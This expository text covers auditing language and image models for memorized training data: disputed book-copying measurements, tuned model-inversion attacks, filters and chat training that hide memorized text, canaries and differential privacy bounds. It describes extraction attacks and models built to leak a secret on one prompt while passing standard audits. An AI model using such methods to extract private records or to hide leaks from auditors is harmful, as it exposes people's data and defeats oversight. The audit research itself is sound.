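How short a match can be and still count is the main issue in a dispute about copyrighted books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that three leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other texts. They measured this as follows:

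1. Divide the book into excerpts and have GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt.
2. Ask the model under test 100 times to turn each summary into a full passage in the author's style.
3. Mark every word of the book that lies in a run of at least five words that also appears in any of the outputs, after trimming five-word stretches that were already in the prompt.
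4. Divide the number of marked words by the length of the book.

Cooper (2026) calls this measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who also led the work on matched comparisons, published the criticism after would-be plaintiffs asked about using the results in court. The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A fluent writer can match five words of a book by coincidence, and the procedure gives the model many chances to do so because it generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains.

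The summaries can leak the answer as well. Suppose a summary says that Anna, who is with her brother Piotr, decides to row out to the island. If the model writes "Anna and Piotr rowed out to the island" and the book has the same words, the procedure counts an eight-word match. The trimming step removes nothing, because the prompt and the match don't share five words in a row.

Two results support the criticism. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. After further training on synthetic stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled, from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest copied run stayed at 18 words.

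Cooper does not dispute the long matches. The longest run in a single output was about 460 words, far too long to be explained by chance or by a summary in the prompt that gave away the book's wording. Liu and colleagues also found that many runs of more than 20 words (39.9% for GPT-4o) came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarized. Both sides accept that the models memorized substantial passages, but they disagree about the percentage of each book that was memorized.

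The missing experiment is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes two checks that bear on the criticism, although Liu and colleagues do not present them as a reply to Cooper. In the first, they compared 30 of the books with outputs the models had written for unrelated books. The average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% for outputs written for the right books. Chance matches alone could account for almost a third of the measured coverage. The share not due to memorization could be larger, because this check misses matches that come from text leaked by the right book's summary.

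The second check tested whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer copied runs. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.09. This makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the long runs. The check provides little evidence about the short ones, because Liu and colleagues used only the longest run for each excerpt.

Other evidence in the paper is mixed. Coverage was higher for books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads, which fits memorization better than leakage, since popular books appear more often online. The three models also covered largely the same words, but they all worked from the same summaries, so either memorization or leakage could explain the agreement.

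The paper therefore gives strong evidence that the models memorized long passages from some of the books, but the figure of 85–90% is unproven. A safer estimate would count only runs of at least 37 words, or subtract the coverage that the same procedure finds in new books.

### When no good control exists

Some texts have no closely matched control outside the training data. The Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle. Cooper and colleagues suggest using looser controls, such as other detective stories that the model has not seen or a wide range of English prose. These controls support only a weaker claim. The auditor can say that a Holmes passage is far more predictable to the model than unseen detective fiction, but not that it is more predictable than an unseen Holmes story would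 be.

It is safer to use several sets of controls and apply the highest threshold. In the book experiment, this meant applying the 10⁻²¹ threshold from the Dan Brown pair to every book, which can only reduce the amount counted as memorized. The controls should also be at least as formulaic as the text under test. Hospital discharge letters, for example, repeat stock phrases, so a threshold taken from news articles would probably be too low and make ordinary letters look memorized.

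Another option is to test the same text on a second model that never saw it in training. If the text is just as predictable to the second model, the first model's high score is not evidence of memorization. Cooper considers this control weaker, and difficult to use for books and leading models. The second model would have to predict ordinary text about as well as the first, and its developer would have to know that the text was not in its training data.

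If the controls are imperfect in any way, the auditor should rely on long passages that score far above the threshold and make no claim about passages that barely exceed it. The auditor should also report where the controls came from, how they differ from the text under test, and whether anyone checked them for older material.

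## Why an attack that recovers nothing can mislead

The same attack on the same model can copy one book in full and recover nothing from another. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a snippet of its opening. When they prompted it with the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model wrote a different story. Prompts of other lengths did no better. The story named characters from the book who do not appear in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the book, perhaps from reviews.

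Either the model did not memorize the wording of *Sandman Slim*, or it did and the attack failed to extract it. An attack can fail on memorized material because its settings are wrong, the scorer rejects a successful recovery, the product withholds what the model would otherwise output, or the measure does not cover that kind of leak. These causes leave different signs and need different remedies.

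### An attack with the wrong settings

An inversion search can stall before it reaches anything recognizable. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) measured how much stalled searches understate leakage. They attacked 13 kinds of face classifier: one with no defense, nine trained with methods designed to limit or study inversion, and three trained with common methods for making classifiers more accurate or reliable. They tested each kind in two architectures and on two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA.

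They used PPA, the generator-based attack described earlier, which researchers often run with its published settings even when a defense interferes with the search. Smith and colleagues changed only two settings. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, tenfold, and they replaced the loss with

loss = −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the classifier assigns to person j. The weight q is 1 − α + α/C for the target and α/C for everyone else, where C is the number of people. They tried α = 0, which gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and α = −0.05, which is called negative label smoothing.

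The difference matters when the classifier is already confident. Each step raises the classifier's raw score for the target in proportion to q − p. At p = 0.999, the push is 0.001 with the ordinary loss and about 0.051 with negative smoothing, which is roughly 50 times as strong. The search can therefore keep improving the face after the classifier is almost certain. The larger steps help with a different problem, where every small change makes the loss worse even though a better face lies farther away.

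The table shows attack accuracy for seven of the ResNet-152 classifiers. "Best" is the highest accuracy among the standard attack and the two modified ones.

| Training method | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, best | CelebA, standard | CelebA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.823 | 0.969 | 0.459 | 0.695 |
| NegLS: makes the classifier overconfident | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.340 | 0.359 |
| TL-DMI: trains only the later layers on private data | 0.151 | 0.459 | 0.281 | 0.513 |
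| Trap-MID: adds a decoy pattern for each person | 0.401 | 0.873 | 0.092 | 0.302 |
| MixUp: trains on blends of photographs | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.256 | 0.668 |
| Adversarial training, stronger version | 0.430 | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.364 |
| AT-AT: makes the classifier fragile | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

On FaceScrub, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for 12 of the 13 classifiers. The exception was AT-AT, a research tool rather than a practical defense. The smallest increases mean little because reporting the best of three attacks can only raise measured leakage, but this effect can't explain the large increases.

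The largest increase, from 0.105 to 0.692, was for NegLS, a defense that trains the classifier to be systematically overconfident. The search depends on small improvements in the face producing small improvements in the loss, and overconfidence suppresses that signal. It does not remove what the classifier learned about the faces, since the classifier still named the person correctly in 91% of new photographs. Smith and colleagues also mapped which pixels the standard attack was adjusting, and the maps for NegLS clearly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, so the information was available to the attack even though it made little use of it.

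The original tests of NegLS tried a higher learning rate and the cross-entropy loss separately, but never together. That combination reaches 0.467, and the higher rate with negative smoothing reaches 0.692. An audit that varies one setting at a time can therefore miss a leak that two ordinary changes together would reveal. It can also rank defenses wrongly. Under the standard attack, RoLSS seemed to leak more than four times as much as NegLS (0.474), but under the best attack it leaked slightly less (0.631).

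Attack accuracy can be inflated, but two other measurements suggest that the increase for NegLS was real. A second evaluation model, trained to resist adversarial examples, recognized 47.6% of the new reconstructions, up from 6.9%. The average distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs, measured with the face-recognition network FaceNet, fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as for the undefended classifier under the standard attack (0.806).

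The new settings help only in some cases, so an auditor has to tune each attack to each model. On CelebA, they hardly changed the result for NegLS. When Smith and colleagues applied them to another attack, IF-GMI, on FaceScrub, attack accuracy improved for only three of the 13 classifiers. It rose from 0.087 to 0.532 for NegLS, one of the three, but fell from 0.976 to 0.908 or 0.781, depending on the loss, for the undefended classifier.

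The clearest sign that an attack is poorly tuned is a result that jumps when the auditor changes an ordinary setting. Another sign is maps that trace a face even though the attack recovers nothing, but an attack can be poorly tuned without them. The maps for Trap-MID showed little of a face, yet the accuracy of the attack on it still more than doubled.

Adversarial robustness, the ability to classify an image correctly despite tiny malicious changes, can also serve as a warning. Smith and colleagues found that more robust classifiers generally leak more, probably because they rely on visible features that an image generator can draw. When an adversary could shift each pixel by up to 0.05% of its range, the NegLS classifier was still right 78% of the time, close to the undefended classifier's 85%. An auditor who saw this similarity should have doubted that NegLS leaked only an eighth as much.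 But low robustness does not show that a model leaks little, since Trap-MID's accuracy under the same test was zero and the best inversion attack on it reached 0.873.

### A scorer that rejects a recovery

Sometimes the attack works but the auditor's scoring method fails to recognize the result. To test this, Smith and colleagues gave the same pictures from the standard attack to two evaluation models. They had trained one in the usual way and the other with adversarial training, which slightly alters the training images to try to fool the model, so that it learns to rely on features people can see.

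| Target model (ResNet-152, FaceScrub) | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.823 | 0.463 |
| RoLSS | 0.474 | 0.470 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| Adversarial training, stronger version | 0.430 | 0.901 |

The adversarially trained target appears to leak about half as much as the undefended one when measured with the standard evaluator, but about twice as much when measured with the other. The evaluators correctly identified 96.9% and 93.3% of real test photographs, so their general accuracy can't explain the disagreement. Smith and colleagues suggest that a standard evaluator relies partly on patterns that people can't see. Reconstructions from an adversarially trained target may show the right face without those patterns, which would cause the standard evaluator to misidentify them.

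However, 0.901 may be too high because the target and the second evaluator had the same kind of training. A picture tuned to one may score well on the other for reasons unrelated to the person's appearance. As a third check, FaceNet was used to measure how far the reconstructions were from the real photographs. The average distance was 0.849 for the adversarially trained target, only slightly farther than the 0.806 for the undefended target. This suggests that 0.430 understates the leak, but it does not confirm 0.901.

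Ho and colleagues found that the standard evaluator also makes the opposite mistake, accepting many pictures that people reject. The direction of the error depends on how the target model was trained, so an auditor can't correct for it by raising or lowering every score.

Text scorers make similar mistakes. Lemley and Cooper compared the model's output with the British edition of *Harry Potter*, but the model used American spelling. The two texts matched by 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. A test that requires identical text would still fail at every "Mum" that the model wrote as "Mom". Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found in an earlier study of open models, *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, that counting near-copies as well as exact ones could double the measured memorization. They caution that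 their similarity threshold may also include some passages that a person would not call copies.

A scorer's mistake is easier to detect than a failed search because the auditor already has the recovered material, as long as they saved the outputs and not just the scores. If two different kinds of scorer disagree sharply about the same outputs, at least one is wrong, and people can look at a sample to find out which.

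### A product that withholds memorized text

Most people use a language model through a product such as ChatGPT, which adds software around the model. Lemley and Cooper point out that this software can keep memorized text from reaching users. An auditor who tests the product would then find no memorization, although the model's weights still encode the text.

One such addition is an output filter, which compares the model's text with a list of protected or training texts and blocks matches. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, has an option to block suggestions that match public code. Ippolito and colleagues found that this option stopped exact copies, but Copilot could still output memorized code with superficial changes.

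The details of Copilot's filter were secret, so researchers built a stricter one to study the problem. Their filter made the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a sequence from the training data. Without being instructed to evade the filter, the models produced close paraphrases of the training text, with misspellings, altered punctuation or synonyms. A model that assigns high probability to a memorized passage tends to return to it after each forced change.

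An exact-match audit can't measure memorization when a filter like this is in place. Suppose the filter blocks every ten-token sequence in a passage. Any output must then differ from the passage at least once in every ten tokens, so the standard test, which requires 50 matching tokens, returns zero whatever the model has memorized. A 50-token copy would contain at least five changes, the most that the near-verbatim test described earlier allows.

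Chat training, which discourages copying, has a similar effect, but it works by changing the weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that existing attacks could extract data from models without chat training but not from ChatGPT. They then developed an attack that made ChatGPT depart from its usual style and output training data 150 times as often as in normal use. An auditor who stopped after the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated how much ChatGPT had memorized.

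Later work on open models found the same pattern. One standard attack recovered nothing from any of the chat models Ko and colleagues tested, but their own attack extracted training text from them.

Liu and colleagues tested the same books on successive versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Before chat training, the model reproduced up to 92.0% of a book by their measure, and the longest copied stretch was 2,680 words. After chat training, that share fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. When they trained the chat version further on novels by a different author, it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. They conclude that chat training hides memorized text without removing it.

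The percentages are doubtful because the measure counts matches as short as five words. Cooper adds that training on novels might make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose, which would raise the percentages without any memorization. But a copied stretch of 2,680 words is hard to explain by chance, even if it combines several outputs. The further training also did not include the tested books. Cooper accepts that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier. The note cites an experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which ChatGPT output pieces of New York Times articles after further training through OpenAI's public service.

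When a product hides memorized text, an attack may work on the original model and fail on the chat version, or work on downloaded weights and fail on the hosted service. Near-copies with frequent small changes suggest a filter, as do answers that stop in the middle of a passage or come back empty. An auditor should record such answers as blocked, since they are not evidence that the model lacks the text.

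A negative result for the product can still be valid evidence about what its users can obtain today. It is much weaker evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download and run without the filter, or whose owner lets customers train it further.

### A measure that does not cover the leak

An auditor with the weights, a well-tuned attack and an accurate scorer can still miss a leak if the audit does not measure extractability, the chance that someone who does not know a text can get it from the model with any prompts at all. Many audits of language models use loss-based scores, which measure how well the model predicts a text. Perplexity, generation probability and many membership tests depend only on the probability the model gives each token after the tokens before it in the same text.

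Che and colleagues proved that how much a model has memorized a text doesn't determine whether the text can be extracted, or vice versa. They measured memorization as the difference in loss-based scores between models trained with and without the text. This difference can be large when nobody can extract the text, and exactly zero when anyone with the right prompt can.

As an example of the first case, suppose the secret is a 20-digit number and, at each position, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct digit and 0.5 to one other. A model that wasn't trained on the number would give the correct digit a probability of 0.1, so the difference of 0.4 is a strong sign of memorization. But there are 2²⁰, or about a million, equally likely candidates for the whole number, so a single guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. More generally, with k equally likely candidates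 for each of L tokens, a list of m guesses contains the secret with a probability of at most m/kᴸ.

The second case is more worrying for an auditor. Loss-based scores only measure how the model behaves when the prompt is the beginning of the text. A model can therefore give the text exactly the probabilities it would have had without training on it, and still output the whole text after an unrelated prompt. Loss-based scores cannot reveal this, however many texts the auditor tests.

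Che and colleagues tested whether real language models can behave this way. They prepared versions of two open models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, that released a secret text word for word in response to one particular prompt. They then ran standard audits without that prompt. The table shows the combined results for both models.

| Test | Secrets of one or two tokens | Secrets of 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
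| The particular prompt | At least 98% recovered | At least 98% recovered |
| The opening of the text as the prompt | 0% recovered | 0% recovered |
| Strongest of five common membership tests, at a false-positive rate of 5% | 8–23% detected | 94–98% detected |
| LiRA, a membership test that trains comparison models | AUROC of 100% | AUROC of 100% |

All of these models passed the standard extraction test, even though the test recovered 92% to 100% of the secrets when the models had learned the texts in the ordinary way. They also passed an unlearning check for word-for-word output, although the particular prompt still recovered the secret in 81% to 100% of attempts.

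The membership tests did better as the secrets got longer. A model that learns a long secret also learns which of its tokens follow which, and this affects the loss-based scores. These models therefore did not show the difference of exactly zero that the theorem gives. For two-token secrets, the difference was 0.116 for Pythia and 0.049 for Qwen, compared with 0.94 and 0.91 when the models learned the same records openly. LiRA detected the secrets at every length, but it requires training many comparison models on similar data, which an outside auditor often can't do.

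Che and colleagues also prepared a system that behaved exactly like a model that had never seen the secret, except after one prompt. LiRA's AUROC fell to 50%, the same as guessing, but that prompt still recovered the secret every time. Every audit they compared across all their test cases missed at least one leak.

Loss-based scores normally change when a model learns a text in the ordinary way, so these failures do not mean that loss-based audits usually miss memorized text. Che and colleagues designed the models to pass, which requires control over the training or the service. Someone who can only add documents to another developer's training data could not do it. The experiment matters most when the audited party has a reason to hide a leak, as a company might if it must prove it has deleted a customer's records.

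A leak of this kind may cause audits to disagree. If LiRA identifies a text as training data but the model never produces it when prompted with the text's opening, the auditor has a reason to try other prompts. In a test of this case on a smaller Pythia model, a loss-based test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but lists of 16 guesses contained the secret in only one of 16 trials. A model can also produce a training text that LiRA fails to identify, so the auditor has to report membership and extraction separately. In the system that defeated LiRA, the audits agreed, and only the one prompt revealed the leak.

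## Making a negative result informative

A failed attack is better evidence when the auditor knows that the same attack succeeds on material the model has memorized. The auditor can check this with canaries, the made-up records described earlier, because the auditor knows exactly which ones went into the training data and how often. Only someone who can add to the training data can plant them, which usually means the developer.

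### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues build a canary from a fixed format and a random secret. In one experiment the format was "The random number is" followed by nine digits, which allows a billion possible secrets, and the planted number was 281265017. After training, they ranked all billion sentences by the probability the model gave them. A canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

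The planted sentence came first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9, the maximum for this format. If it had come 1,000th, the exposure would have been about 19.9. A canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses someone needs to find the right secret when trying candidates in the model's order.

Ranking a billion sentences is slow, so auditors often compare the canary with a random sample of n alternatives. The maximum exposure is then log₂(n) (Jagielski, 2023, *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*). With 1,000 alternatives, exposure can't exceed 10, and a canary that ranks first in the sample might still be hundreds of thousands of places down the full list. The average exposure of many canaries should also be about 1.44 even if the model has memorized none of them, because a few rank high by luck.

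Exposure helps show whether a failed extraction came close. In the example, the model's most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding from the format alone would have missed the secret even though it ranked first out of a billion. In the Smart Compose test described earlier, even the most repeated canary reached an exposure of only 10. An extraction attack that recovers nothing is stronger evidence against memorization when exposure is also low, although exposure has the same blind spot as other loss-based scores.

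Training settings also affect how much a model memorizes. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different settings. One memorized a canary strongly enough for it to be extracted after nine insertions, while the other memorized it much less. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* therefore recommends planting canaries in the training run that produces the released model, which also avoids a second run.

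### What zero recoveries can rule out

If an attack recovers a share r of canaries on average, the chance that it misses all n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the recovery rate:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an attack recovers none of 300 canaries, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 canaries.

The bound applies only to that attack and to records of that kind repeated the same number of times. Even with a bound of 1%, the attack could still recover 10,000 records from a dataset of a million similar ones.

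The calculation also assumes that the canaries are independent, but canaries in the same training run can affect one another. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found that designing canaries to interfere less raised estimates of leakage. A zero from 300 canaries in one run may therefore be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### Checking the attack on a known case

In a positive control, the auditor checks that the attack finds something the auditor knows the model memorized. In *SoK*, Wen and colleagues added a black square 16 pixels wide to the bottom-right corner of some training photographs. They describe this pattern as strongly memorized. They then ran several attacks from their benchmark on the classifier, and DeepInversion and Revealer clearly reproduced the square.

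Inv-Alignment trains a second network to turn the classifier's outputs back into images. Its reconstructions never showed the square, even though Wen and colleagues had included pictures with the square in the second network's training data. If Inv-Alignment reveals no trace of a pattern in another model, that is therefore very weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

This control is fairly easy to pass, because many photographs shared the square. An attack might recover a repeated pattern and still miss a detail that appears in only one photograph. An auditor concerned about single photographs should plant a different mark in each of several photographs.

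### From canaries to real records

Canaries must represent the records that the auditor cares about. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* describes a trade-off between very unusual canaries, which approximate the worst case, and canaries that resemble users' data, which are better for reassuring those users. As a compromise, it uses a language model to write texts in the style of the private data, with a sampling setting that makes unlikely words more common. The auditor plants some of these texts in the training data and keeps others out as controls.

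Resemblance in style may not be enough. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. Each canary included a customer's name and a four-digit code, which the model had to give in its answer. The researchers left the code in the question in some runs and redacted it in others, but they always hid it when they tested for memorization. With 10,000 possible codes, exposure could be at most 13.29.

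Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions when the code was visible during training, but reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the code was redacted. The model could copy a visible code without learning to associate it with the customer. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

Suppose a company trains a model on its customer-service messages. Some customers type their phone numbers, and the replies repeat them. Other replies contain account details that an employee looked up. Canaries modeled on the phone numbers could show almost no memorization even though the model memorized the account details.

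Timing also had a large effect. Among canaries that appeared eight times, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared those seen in the first fifth of training with those seen in the last fifth. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for the early canaries and 13.29 for the late ones. When the learning rate declined during training, the early canaries had the higher median exposure, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones.

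The other canaries in the run also changed the result. In a model that reads screenshots, canaries that appeared twice had a median exposure of 9.97. When the researchers added other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median for the original canaries rose to 14.29, that test's maximum, although those canaries and their positions had not changed. This is the opposite of the interference described above, so an auditor can't assume the error always goes in one direction.

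Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that none of these experiments measures how easily an attack could extract real records. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) similarly notes that, for synthetic data, canaries can improve a membership test without explaining why natural records leak. An auditor should therefore vary the position and form of the canaries, and also test some real training records where the law and the data owner allow it.

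### Repetition and private fine-tuning

Real records often appear more than once in training data, and an audit that plants each canary only once can miss leaks caused by repetition. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small language models. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times, preceded by the same text as in its source. The attack prompted the models with that text to recover the missing address or number. The table shows the share that greedy decoding recovered, averaged over three training runs.

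| Model and training | 1 time | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| All four, differentially private | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

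If each canary had been inserted only once, all four models would have looked nearly safe. At 50 insertions, every canary could be recovered from two of them. Each insertion count used different canaries, so Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 canaries at five of the counts. The recovery rate rose from zero at one insertion to 98% at 50.

The last row is for DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training. It caps the size of each training example's effect on the weights, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise. Noor and colleagues set epsilon to 5. Drawing ten random samples per canary also recovered nothing. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It cut LLaMA's rate at ten insertions from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at 50 insertions LLaMA's rate was still 100%, and Gemma-3's rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

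The attack recovered no canaries after private training in 9,600 tests, but this result is less precise than the number of tests implies. The tests reuse the same 800 canaries across four models and three runs, and most of these canaries were inserted only a few times. Only 80 were inserted 50 times, so for a single model, the 95% upper bound on the recovery rate at 50 insertions is about 3.7%. The positive control is strong, since the same attack recovered 46% to 100% of the same canaries after ordinary training.

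The private models might have leaked less simply because they learned less. LLaMA's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. But in separate runs with settings tuned for each model, the private Gemma-2-2B still scored 0.962 out of 1 at finding personal details in text, compared with 0.995 after ordinary training, and the attack recovered none of its canaries. Average exposure in those runs was between 1.47 and 1.65 for the private models, close to the 1.44 expected without memorization, and between 2.5 and 9.0 for the ordinary models.

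Exposure was less useful for predicting which canaries the attack would recover, with an AUROC of only 69% across the models trained without noise. Noor and colleagues also caution that more samples or better prompts could reveal more, and that larger models may behave differently.

A separate limit is that a privacy guarantee for pretraining data does not extend to data added later. VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, but after ordinary fine-tuning, almost half of the canaries that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data could be extracted.

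### What a formal guarantee adds

Canary tests cover the attacks that the auditor ran. A differential privacy guarantee covers every attack on the finished model, including prompts that nobody has thought of. Che and colleagues proved that the chance of extracting a secret is at most

1 − f(κ)

where κ is the chance of guessing the secret without the model, and f describes the strength of the guarantee. To see what f means, imagine someone who examines the model and tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. If that person raises false alarms at a rate α, then f(α) is the lowest rate at which they can miss a record that was there, and 1 − f(α) is the highest rate at which they can detect it.

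An extraction attack can serve as such a test if it outputs "in the training data" whenever its guess matches the secret. If the model was trained without the secret, the guess matches with probability at most κ, so the test's false-alarm rate is at most κ. The probability of a match on a model trained with the secret is therefore at most 1 − f(κ).

For pure differential privacy, the simplest version, the bound is the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ). When ε is 5, e^ε is about 148. The table gives the bound for a single guess.

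| Equally likely secrets | Chance without the model | Highest chance with the model, one copy in the data | Highest chance, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 14.8% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The same guarantee is nearly useless for a secret with 100 possible values and strong for one with a million. Its strength depends on how many possibilities remain for the attacker. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, but someone who already knows the first seven digits has only 1,000 left to try, and the bound rises to about 15%. Extra guesses also weaken the guarantee, since ten guesses among 10,000 values are as good as one among 1,000.

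Duplicates weaken the guarantee quickly because it usually covers one training record at a time. The auditor finds the bound for two copies by applying the formula twice, using the first result as the new κ. With 1,000 possible secrets and an epsilon of 5, the bound rises from 0.1% with no copies to 14.8% with one and 99.4% with two. With 50 copies, it offers no useful protection even for a full phone number. The zero that Noor and colleagues found at 50 insertions is therefore an experimental result that the guarantee could not have ensured. Developers can limit this problem by removing duplicates or by applying the guarantee to all of one person's records together.

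DP-SGD provides a slightly weaker guarantee, which raises the simple bound e^ε · κ by at most a second parameter, δ. Noor and colleagues set δ to 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points.

These figures are upper limits, and a particular model may leak far less. Che and colleagues proved that some differentially private methods reach the bound, so no formula based on epsilon alone could give a tighter one. A model can also memorize a good deal and still satisfy the guarantee. At an epsilon of 5, a record's counterfactual memorization score can be as high as 0.987 out of 1. A developer can therefore use the guarantee to argue that hard-to-guess secrets are difficult to extract, but not that the model has memorized nothing.

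A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the developer implemented it correctly. Auditors can help check this by planting secrets, called canaries, in the training data and trying to recover them. Each secret must be drawn from many possible values. If an auditor plants one of 100 possible codes and the attack recovers it 99% of the time, the result is still consistent with an epsilon of 5. The same recovery rate with a million possible codes would rule out an epsilon of 5.

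### Scores that need no attack

A developer can also measure, during training, how much each item could have affected the model. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score for this. An item's gradient g lists how the error on that item changes with each weight, and so determines how training on the item moves the weights. The score at one training step is

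GNQ = gᵀ S⁻¹ g

where S summarizes the gradients of the other items, plus a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when an item moves the weights in a direction that few other items do. Under the paper's assumptions, the total over all steps sets an upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether the item was in the training data.

Calculating the score directly would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Abdelghafar and colleagues found an equivalent calculation whose matrix has only one row and one column for each item in the current batch. Using it made each training step about 12% slower on GPT-2, a small language model.

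Researchers tested the gradient uniqueness score by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as one about a squirrel that lives on moonlight. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of selected sentences and checked whether it completed them exactly. It completed all 20 of the sentences with the highest gradient uniqueness, compared with 7 of the 20 with the highest counterfactual memorization and 5 and 9 in two random samples of 20. The well-known facts tended to have low gradient uniqueness, which suits an audit of memorization.

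The score is better for ranking items than for declaring them safe. In a test on news articles, the attack extracted about 70% of the group with the highest scores but almost 90% of the next group. The proof assumes that gradients follow a normal distribution and that the developer uses a simple form of training. The fast version compares an item only with others in its batch. Under the formula, two identical texts in the same batch both receive low scores, even though repetition makes extraction easier. No established method converts a score into a probability of extraction.

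Still, the ranking can strengthen a negative result. An attack that fails on the 1,000 highest-scoring records is better evidence than one that fails on 1,000 random records, as long as the auditor checks duplicates separately.

### Reporting a negative result

A report that an attack recovered nothing should state:

- the material the auditor looked for, the exact version of the model, and whether the test used the weights or a product with filters
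- the attack and its settings, the number of prompts and samples per record, and the rule for counting a recovery
- the positive control, and how often the same attack succeeded on it
- the number of canaries or known training records tested, the number recovered, and the 95% upper bound on the recovery rate
- the form of the canaries, including how many values each secret could take, whether the secret was visible in the training input, how often and when it appeared, and which other canaries were in the run
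- the exposure of the canaries, next to that of similar records kept out of the training data
- any differential privacy guarantee, with its epsilon and δ, the stages of training it covers, whether it protects single records or whole people, and how the developer handled duplicates
- the attacks the auditor could not run, such as further training of the model

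## Auditing for personal data

An auditor looking for personal data has to show that the model can disclose something about an identifiable person, and that the disclosure comes from what the model learned about that person in training. A correct answer isn't enough, because the model may have copied it from the prompt or inferred it from general patterns. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the output doesn't have to contain a name. A recognizable face reconstructed from a classifier can qualify, as can an unusual sequence of hospital visits that somebody could match to a patient.

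### Recovering a record and inferring an attribute

In record recovery, the model outputs a training record or part of one, such as the dates and results of a patient's blood tests. In attribute inference, someone supplies facts about a person and uses the model to infer another, such as a diagnosis. An inference can be correct even if the person's data was not used to train the model, as the warfarin attack showed.

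*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A good model should suspect tuberculosis if the prompt mentions weight loss and a cough. But if the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model predicts tuberculosis because this patient's diagnosis was in the training data, the model has disclosed that diagnosis.

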